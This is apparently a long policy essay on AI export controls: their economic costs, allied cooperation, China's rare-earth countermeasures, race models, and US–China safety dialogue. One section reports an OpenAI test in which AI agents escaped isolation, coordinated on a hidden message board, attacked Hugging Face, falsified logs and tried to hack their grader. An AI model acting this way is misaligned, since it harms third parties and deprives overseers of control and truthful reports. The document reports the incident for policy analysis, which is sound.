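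Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. The June letter didn't formally contradict this, because Lutnick relied on ECRA instead, but it changed what "voluntary" meant in the order. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the order's pathway, and that the companies now knew this. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the real question facing the industry is how voluntary the process is.

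Developers were cooperating before the framework was due. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. It described this as a short-term step, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company called such reviews unsustainable. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

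Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed rating each jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion matches the incremental approach that Hoefer described. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have scored low on that criterion.

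BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips didn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials identify the technical features that worry them, BIS could put the models in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet permanently placed on the control list. Developers could then check the threshold before releasing a model. BIS would still have to show that a customer who never receives the model has been sent something, unless Congress gives it power over remote access.

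## What controls cost the country that imposes them, and whether others follow

A company that can't sell to a foreign buyer loses the sale, and the buyer may take the order to another country. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reported estimates of the cost for recent years that ranged from $500 million to $14 billion. The estimates differ partly because people count different things. The service pointed out that the cost to the economy is usually only a fraction of the lost sales. A factory that loses a $10 million order also avoids spending on materials and wages, and its workers may make something else.

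### Satellites leave the United States, or seem to

Critics of export controls cite communications satellites more than any other case. The State Department licensed them as weapons for most of the period after 1976, under its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 the government moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, which made it easier to sell them and to work with foreigners.

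Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in 1995 and 1996. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese find out why, and officials feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded in 1998 by ordering satellites back onto the munitions list, and the State Department took over licensing them in 1999. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) points out that the alleged violations mainly concerned information about rockets, which the satellite licences had never covered.

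Under the stricter rules, a European satellite with American parts could not launch on a Chinese rocket. This gave European manufacturers a reason to leave the parts out, because a Chinese launch could cost up to 40 per cent less than a Western one, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and the first one flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian equipment maker, said the company had also cut back on American material because of licensing delays, after buying much of its material in the United States before the rules tightened (Via Satellite, *ITAR*, 2008).

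The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that the industry lost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year (Space War, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*, 2012). Other estimates are lower. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, based on answers from 202 companies, put losses at $2.35 billion for 2003 to 2006, or about $600 million a year. A Commerce Department survey found losses of $1 billion to $2 billion over the four years from 2009 to 2012. The Space Review suggested a total of $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999, based partly on executives' guesses about contracts they had missed. All these figures rely heavily on companies that wanted looser rules, and a company can't be sure it would have won an order without the controls.

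Market share is weaker evidence of the controls' cost than it seems. The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, but Hoffner shows that it had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Two years before that peak, William Reinsch, who had once run Commerce's export controls, told Via Satellite (2011) that the share was "permanently lost".

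Hoffner blames much of the fall on the collapse of the telecommunications boom around 2001, which bankrupted several American satellite operators. He also notes that the statistics record a satellite's revenue at launch, usually at least three years after the order. Some of the satellites launched in 2002 must therefore have been ordered before the rules changed.

Orders don't have that lag, and they had already shifted. In 2000 European manufacturers won 16 and American ones 13, which the American industry blamed on both export controls and stronger European competition (Flight International, 2001). With only 29 orders that year, though, each was worth more than three percentage points of market share. The ITAR-free satellite can't explain the result, because Alcatel didn't start marketing it until 2002. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the product by 2013. American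 investigators found that the best-selling model had contained American parts all along, which suppliers had shipped without the required licences.

The companies that made satellite parts may not have recovered as the satellite makers did. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, says the European Union subsidised replacements for American components and smaller American suppliers left the business. In the Commerce survey, 257 respondents said the rules had encouraged foreign firms to design out or avoid American space products. The controls probably cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year and drove some suppliers away permanently, but the fall to a 41 per cent share is a poor measure of the damage.

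A defence law for the 2013 fiscal year allowed the government to undo the change, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's list in November 2014. But Congress kept the embargo on China. A foreign satellite with any American content still couldn't go there, so buyers who wanted a cheap Chinese launch still had a reason to avoid American parts. Hoffner thinks keeping this restriction made the rest of the reform politically possible.

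### The National Academies' estimate of 1987

In January 1987, a panel of the US National Academies published an estimate of what the whole control system cost the American economy. Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, which sets out the calculation, estimated the cost at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

To estimate how much controls reduced American exports, William Finan, an economic consultant, began with analytic instruments. American officials had loosened and then tightened their interpretation of the CoCom rules for these products, so he could compare exports under the two interpretations. The stricter one seemed to reduce them by 7 to 12 per cent. He applied a rate of 10 per cent to all American manufactures that needed individual licences for sale to other CoCom countries. He used higher rates for other Western buyers,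 half the rate for goods under bulk licences, and a tenth of the rate for goods that exporters could ship without applying for a licence.

Finan estimated that the controls led to $5.9 billion of lost sales to Western countries and $1.4 billion of lost sales to the Soviet bloc. He added about $2 billion for paperwork, refused licences, lost profits and reduced research. To estimate the number of jobs lost, he multiplied the $7.3 billion of lost exports by a standard ratio of 25,800 jobs per billion dollars.

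Most of the total therefore depends on one product category and judgements about how far to scale it. Finan called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate. It counts some money twice, because it adds lost profits to the sales that would have produced them. But he left out several costs, such as lost sales from small firms that never tried to export and from customers who stopped buying American products over the following decade, and he thought the estimate was too low.

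The pattern of losses may be more useful than the total. About 97 per cent of licensed sales went to Western countries, where American firms faced more complicated rules than their foreign competitors. Finan argued that losses were greatest for goods of low or medium military importance, because buyers could get them elsewhere. Controlling these goods also did the least for security. In Europe, the panel repeatedly heard that companies were switching to suppliers outside the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

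The Pentagon rejected the conclusion. Stephen Bryen, its official in charge of trade security, said that weaker controls would hand the Soviets American technology (Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987)). The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. This estimate isn't directly comparable with Finan's $9.3 billion, because it covers technology the Soviets obtained despite the controls. The benefit of the controls was the extra military spending they prevented, and neither side had a figure for that.

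### American companies with blacklisted customers

Better data now come from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. The researchers collected 732 Chinese names by hand, matched them with a database of suppliers and customers, and compared the affected American suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers.

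In the weeks after an export-control listing, the share prices of affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 per cent relative to what general market movements would predict. That is a loss in market value of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion for all 156 companies in this part of the study. Allowing for statistical error, the average fall over the first few days was between 1.5 and 3.8 per cent, which would mean a total loss of roughly $80 billion to $200 billion for the same companies.

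After BIS listed some of their Chinese customers, suppliers' sales fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent compared with similar firms. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared the goods would be resold or that BIS would list those customers next. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers showed no sign of replacing the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

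The $130 billion is a one-time fall in the companies' market value, so it isn't comparable with Finan's annual figure. Some of it may reflect fear of later restrictions rather than lost sales to the listed customer. A follow-up paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli's *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that mutual fund managers who held these shares reacted by selling shares in exporters to China more generally.

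Lost sales could plausibly weaken innovation by leaving companies less money for research, as people often argue, but neither the New York Fed study nor Finan's tested this. The New York Fed study found no significant fall in American suppliers' capital investment, which is mildly reassuring, though it didn't measure their research spending or patents. Finan arrived at his half a billion dollars of lost research by assuming that companies would have spent a fixed share of the missing revenue on it.

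### Nvidia's sales to China

The stock-market sample ends in 2022, so it says little about the chip controls that began that October. Nvidia's accounts give a more direct view. In the year to January 2022, the last full one before those controls, the company reported $7.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, or about 26 per cent of the total. Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives later figures, from which the shares below follow:

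| Year to late January | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20 per cent |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19 per cent |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9 per cent |

The 2022 figure is only roughly comparable. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia has since switched from assigning revenue by shipping destination to assigning it by the location of the customer's headquarters. Still, Nvidia's Chinese revenue clearly grew for more than two years under the controls, while the company sold chips designed to comply with them.

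In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion and wrote off $4.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

If China had still provided 19 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, with sales elsewhere unchanged, Nvidia would have sold about $47 billion there, $27 billion more than it did. That is a high estimate of the loss, because Nvidia might not have had enough chips to fill the orders and Beijing was itself discouraging some purchases.

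Nvidia has hardly suffered overall. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China (Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026)). Demand for AI chips outside China was growing so fast that Nvidia easily found other buyers, unlike most of the suppliers in the New York Fed study. A maker of ordinary electronic parts can't count on replacing a lost Chinese customer so easily. If the AI boom ends, Nvidia can't either, and by then Chinese developers may have settled on Huawei's software.

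### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Lost sales are harder to justify when the buyer can get the technology elsewhere. The New York Fed researchers found that blacklisted Chinese companies took on new Chinese suppliers, and that their existing suppliers outside the United States sold more after the American controls took effect. A country that controls a technology alone therefore has an incentive to stop its allies from selling it.

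The United States tried to force its European allies to follow its controls in the dispute over a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies were making turbines and compressors for the pipeline, some under licence from American firms. President Reagan first banned only American companies from supplying it, in response to martial law in Poland. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European manufacturers using American technology, even where they had already signed contracts.

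European governments wanted the gas and the jobs. They resented an American order to break contracts, especially because American farmers were still selling grain to Moscow. France ordered companies on its territory to deliver, and Britain forbade several of its companies to comply with the American ban. Washington punished some of the firms by cutting them off from American goods, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

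The resentment continued after the pipeline sanctions ended. Krige and Daniels, in Issues in Science and Technology, quote a 1984 memo from the British computer maker ICL that complained of American "technological imperialism". ICL suspected that Washington was using security as an excuse to keep American companies ahead of their Western competitors. Washington could not use its CoCom veto to block these sales, because the members had never agreed to control them.

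### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for the other main suppliers. It needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and shares the market for older kinds with two Japanese companies. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but China could still buy the next most advanced.

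After months of American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to tighten their export controls on chipmaking equipment. Japan's new licence requirements took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. Dutch requirements followed that September for the more advanced ASML machines that were not already controlled. In September 2024 the Netherlands added two older models, which the United States had been controlling by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines with American parts. Neither country's rules name China.

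The delay gave listed Chinese companies time to buy more of ASML's lithography machines, which Crosignani and colleagues cite as an example of how China adapted. These machines can work for many years, so the ones bought in those months will keep producing chips long after the controls took effect.

These allies probably followed, when the Europeans of 1982 didn't, partly because the request concerned a short list of machines with an obvious connection to advanced chips, whereas the pipeline sanctions punished Moscow for events in Poland. Another reason is that the Dutch and Japanese controls mostly affected future orders. The United States also had leverage, because ASML depends on American parts and BIS could claim jurisdiction over its machines if the Dutch did nothing. By adopting their own controls, the two governments at least kept the licensing decisions at home.

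That cooperation has limits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the United States has more at stake than its partners in security competition with China, and less in trade. American officials later asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron from maintaining equipment at Chinese factories. A maintenance ban would affect machines China already has, so it could undo some of the benefit of stockpiling. It would also require the companies to abandon customers who had bought their machines lawfully, which is closer to what Reagan asked of European firms.

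### China builds its own system

China has responded partly by copying American methods. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, created a single framework for licences, control lists and restrictions on named buyers. Under the law, China claims authority over people abroad who break the rules, and can take countermeasures against countries that "abuse" export controls to harm it.

A few months earlier, in August 2020, Beijing had added several AI technologies to a separate catalogue of restricted exports, including technology for recommending content to users based on their data. The Trump administration was then trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok depends on a recommendation algorithm of this kind, and ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to include it in a sale. The rule gave the Chinese government a say in a deal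 between companies without controlling any physical goods.

Minerals gave China more leverage, because it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the expanded American chip controls. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths.

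The controls of October 2025 went much further. They added five more rare earths, along with processing equipment and some battery materials, and for the first time covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). For listed products such as certain magnets, the threshold was Chinese material worth 0.1 per cent of the product's value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 per cent. A German company selling $1 million worth of these magnets to a Japanese customer would have needed a Chinese licence if they contained $1,000 of listed Chinese material. Beijing also said it would review, case by case, exports of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

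After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended these controls for a year, before the 0.1 per cent rule had taken effect. It has since extended the suspension by two months (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). A separate extension covers the ban on minerals for the United States, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

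| Chinese control | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| Rare-earth and battery controls of October 2025, including those on foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |

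As part of the same truce, the United States suspended the BIS rule on affiliates of listed companies, which had been issued only days before the Chinese announcement. That timing doesn't prove Beijing was reacting to the rule, since broad new controls take time to draft. But the truce shows that when the target can cut off something important in return, the controlling country may have to give up some of its own controls to get it back. Neither Finan nor the New York Fed counted that loss.

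### If the technology is smarter than people

Nobody has measured what controls on smarter-than-human AI would cost or achieve, so arguments about them are conjecture. The simplest argument is that the stakes would far exceed the costs. Suppose controls cost the United States $50 billion a year, Huang's valuation of the whole Chinese AI market, for five years. A government that put the harm from a rival's decisive lead at $25 trillion would break even if the controls made that lead one percentage point less likely. But both the harm and the percentage are guesses, and a large enough estimate of the harm can justify almost any control. The calculation also omits the chance that controls make the outcome worse, for example by speeding up China's own chip industry.

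The commercial cost could fall or rise. If AI becomes so valuable that American companies would buy every advanced chip available, refusing Chinese customers would cost Nvidia very little. But if AI also becomes good at designing chips and factories, a blocked buyer might replace its suppliers in two years instead of ten. The seller would then lose the market permanently, and the controls would have delayed the buyer for much less time.

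Allies might have more reason to join the controls if joining got them a share of the most capable systems. They might equally fear helping one country gain power over everyone, including them. The Netherlands could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to American models in return for keeping ASML's machines out of China, a much larger concession than it could have asked for in 2023.

China would have more reason to retaliate and to accept the damage to its own exporters. A six-month shortage of rare earths is expensive but tolerable for an ordinary manufacturer. If the leading AI developers are only months apart, however, a shortage that delayed new chips or data centres by six months could eliminate the lead the controls were meant to protect. The United States could reduce that risk by stockpiling the materials now, while the October 2025 controls are suspended, but China's licence requirement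 for the seven other rare earths still gives Beijing some control over how much the United States can buy.

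## Do controls make dangerous AI less likely?

Critics of export controls point out that keeping a rival behind doesn't by itself make AI safe. The argument that holding China back improves safety has three steps: the controls widen the American lead, American developers or their government use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously, and China doesn't respond in a way that creates as much danger as the caution removed. China might, for example, cut its own safety work, steal a model or attack a data centre.

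If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. The non-proliferation argument depends on fewer steps, because a terrorist group that never gets a dangerous model can't misuse it, however hasty American laboratories are.

There is reasonable evidence for the first step, though controls account for only part of the American lead. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely. Some of the benefit of following comes from distillation and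 published research, which chip controls don't restrict.

### Whether the leader spends its lead

Amodei has long described a lead in AI as time that can be used for safety work. In early 2025 he proposed using export controls to stay two years ahead of China and devoting part of that time to safeguards, as Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reported. He said that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pressing ahead with development.

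In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to start slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models more reliable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company voiced support.

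Developers had also begun to pause some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Anthropic said in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will sometimes choose caution over speed. But they were responses to particular failures, and nobody has shown that the companies would have kept training if China had been closer behind. The pauses also gave up little time, since two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead.

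A longer slowdown faces two obstacles that a lead over China doesn't remove. One is competition among American companies, because a laboratory that is six months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of an American rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The other is the US government, which would rather keep the lead than use it to slow down. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*). David Sacks, who put the lead at only six to nine months, drew the same conclusion from its size, saying "So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

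Amodei acknowledges that America's lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and he wants that lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He can consistently want controls to extend the lead and caution to use some of it up. But someone has to decide when the lead is large enough to slow down, and a government that thinks every month counts may never decide that it is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one. A slowdown could protect the company's position.

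Caution may shrink the American lead less than Sacks assumes. If American laboratories held back each new model for an extra six months of testing, ChinaTalk argues, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for models to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change. Restricting how much computing power goes into research would shrink the lead more. At Amodei's rough rate of a fourfold fall in training costs each year, a laboratory that gave up half its computing power would reach each level of ability about six months later. That delay would erase roughly the whole current lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to follow. ChinaTalk expects such a policy to use up part of the lead but not all of it.

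### How a rival might respond

Nobody can run an experiment on the third step, so most of the evidence comes from game theory. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the standard model in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, several teams of differing capability each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the risk of disaster for everyone. Each team has a reason to cut safety a little to get ahead, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

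Whether a wide lead helps depends on what the modeller assumes each side wants. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, any country that pauses alone is worse off by definition. But the formula leaves out the risk of disaster, so the result is of little use for judging countries that fear losing control of AI as well as losing to each other.

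*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both fears. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence it has built, which harms both states. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone.

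| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Stable outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (no lead) | Both pause, or both race | 0 or 15 per cent |
| 88 per cent | Leader pauses, laggard races | 6 per cent |
| 98 per cent | Leader pauses, laggard races | 1 per cent |

Equal rivals can reach the safest outcome, in which both pause, but only if they trust each other. If one rival leads, that outcome is impossible, because the one behind will almost certainly lose if it pauses and might as well gamble. A lead is still much safer than a race between equals, and a bigger lead is safer than a small one. So in this model, controls help if equal rivals would have raced and do harm if they would have paused together. Judging by what Trump and Sacks have said, a race seems more likely.

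The benefit disappears if the leader doesn't pause. If both states think losing control is only as bad as winning is good, even the one with an 88 per cent chance of winning races, and the risk goes back to 15 per cent however far ahead the leader is.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses the same model to criticise Amodei. It argues that the laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips won't increase that fear. This is right about the laggard's incentives, but having fewer chips makes the laggard less likely to win its gamble, which is why the risk in the table falls from 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

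The model has strong assumptions. Each state chooses once, both know how far apart they are, and the race ends with the first superintelligence. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

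If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed no longer makes sense, even against a rival that always races. At levels in between, the firms can settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers the level of risk at which restraint becomes possible. In the simplest version of the model, with one set of illustrative numbers, raising the speed of safety research from 50% to 90% of a firm's top speed cuts that level by 80%.

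Two features of this model are a problem for a policy of denial. When the firms restrain themselves, the leader stops and may let the follower catch up, and then they advance together. A leader determined to stay as far ahead as possible wouldn't do this. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can develop more capable AI in secret, because it can build a large lead before its rival notices. If chip controls push Chinese developers towards smuggled chips and hidden data centres, American officials will know less about what those developers are doing.

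Other models give denial more support. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that isn't very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same holds when the competitors are only moderately adversarial, but not in every bitter rivalry. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, which is how Trump and Amodei both describe the AI race.

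These models account for haste better than for theft or force. A country short of chips has more reason to steal the weights of trained models. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage if one side seems close to sole possession of superintelligence. China's statements so far aren't encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. This shows how a call for caution sounds when it comes with a call for tighter chip controls, though a state newspaper would probably say the same thing whatever Beijing planned to do.

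### An attack that crossed no border

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and the outside world. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. They falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. According to Amodei's essay, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

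The damage was minor. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Others may reasonably doubt his timing. He also says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

OpenAI needed no export licence for the test, and an export rule could not have required better isolation, limited the number of agents or made the company report what happened. If the agents sent attack code to a computer abroad, a lawyer might call that an unlicensed export, but the licence requirement wouldn't have stopped the agents from sending it. An emergency letter like the one Anthropic received in June could have cut off foreign users and OpenAI's foreign engineers from the model, but its American engineers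 could still have run the same test.

Export controls could make a similar accident elsewhere less likely. Running hundreds of capable agents at once takes a lot of computing power, so it could happen in fewer places if there were fewer chips abroad. BIS could also make chip licences depend on how the buyer isolates dangerous tests. A data centre in Malaysia would then have to meet a safety standard, but export law can't impose that standard on a laboratory in San Francisco.

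A longer lead wouldn't have prevented the attack either, since it happened in the country that was already ahead. A longer delay before public release wouldn't have helped, because the agents escaped during a test. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find the weakness in the test's isolation before the agents escaped.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

If an accident in one country can harm a rival, the rival has a reason to help prevent it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how this worked with nuclear weapons. One of his examples is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a weapon without the right code. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about these locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.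 In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with similar technology.

Ding argues that the technology affects whether such sharing succeeds. An official can explain the idea of a coded lock in a conversation, but a sophisticated lock sits deep inside a weapon, so engineers who help install one have to discuss the weapon's design. That discussion could reveal secrets on both sides and requires trust that the engineers have built up over years.

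The same distinction applies to AI. An American company whose agents had secretly exchanged messages during a test could warn a Chinese company to check for the same behavior without revealing anything about how to train a better model. But to help the Chinese company examine its model's internal workings, the American company would need access to the model. Some safety methods also improve the product. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful both as an assistant and as a weapon.

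Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues try to sort this research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) by whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. They conclude that methods for verifying what AI developers are doing and shared protocols for safe practice may be suitable areas for cooperation. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share in full, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains some of the knowledge needed to make one.

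Export law allows companies to share much of their safety research, since published research isn't subject to the EAR. Unpublished details of a company's safety methods may be, so a company that wanted to warn a Chinese laboratory quickly might have to either publish everything or get legal advice first. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, which is another reason to share. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make cooperation on essential safety research much harder.

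### The US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned another exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI".

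Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and the two sides were setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to one of the areas Bucknall and colleagues recommend. He announced no limits on what either country may build.

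Even to set up a hotline, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to tell each other, according to Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA. One likely reason for a call is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a hospital in Shanghai instead of Hugging Face, a prompt call might have persuaded Beijing that the attack was an accident, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack.

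Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits. He thinks talks can still help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Controls as part of an agreement

A government can impose export controls without its rival's consent, which an agreement would require. But an agreement can also cover the leading country's own laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack began.

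One model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for access to nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed an AI version in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other members and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The chip register and inspections that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose could show whether members were complying. Under such a deal, a country could earn access to chips by its conduct, which China can't do under current American rules.

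Amodei wants an agreement with China that doesn't trade chips for restraint. His September essay describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he supports pursuing coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". China would get American restraint in return for its own, and if Beijing fears an American superintelligence, that could be worth more to it than a shipment of H200s. A full pause would be hard to reach on these terms, because China would be agreeing to stop while it was behind.

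Inspectors would also have to detect cheating. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where outsiders couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares one of his levels, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, with the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies could tell the difference if China let them in.

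Chips are easier to count, but a register would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output in 2026 will be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. If 5 per cent of that output was missing from the register, China would have the equivalent of 44,000 H100s that inspectors didn't know about. Linked together and running at 40 per cent of full speed, these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. Smuggled chips would add to the hidden stock. Inspectors would therefore need access to Huawei's factories as well as its customers, and a way to trace chips that left the United States years ago.

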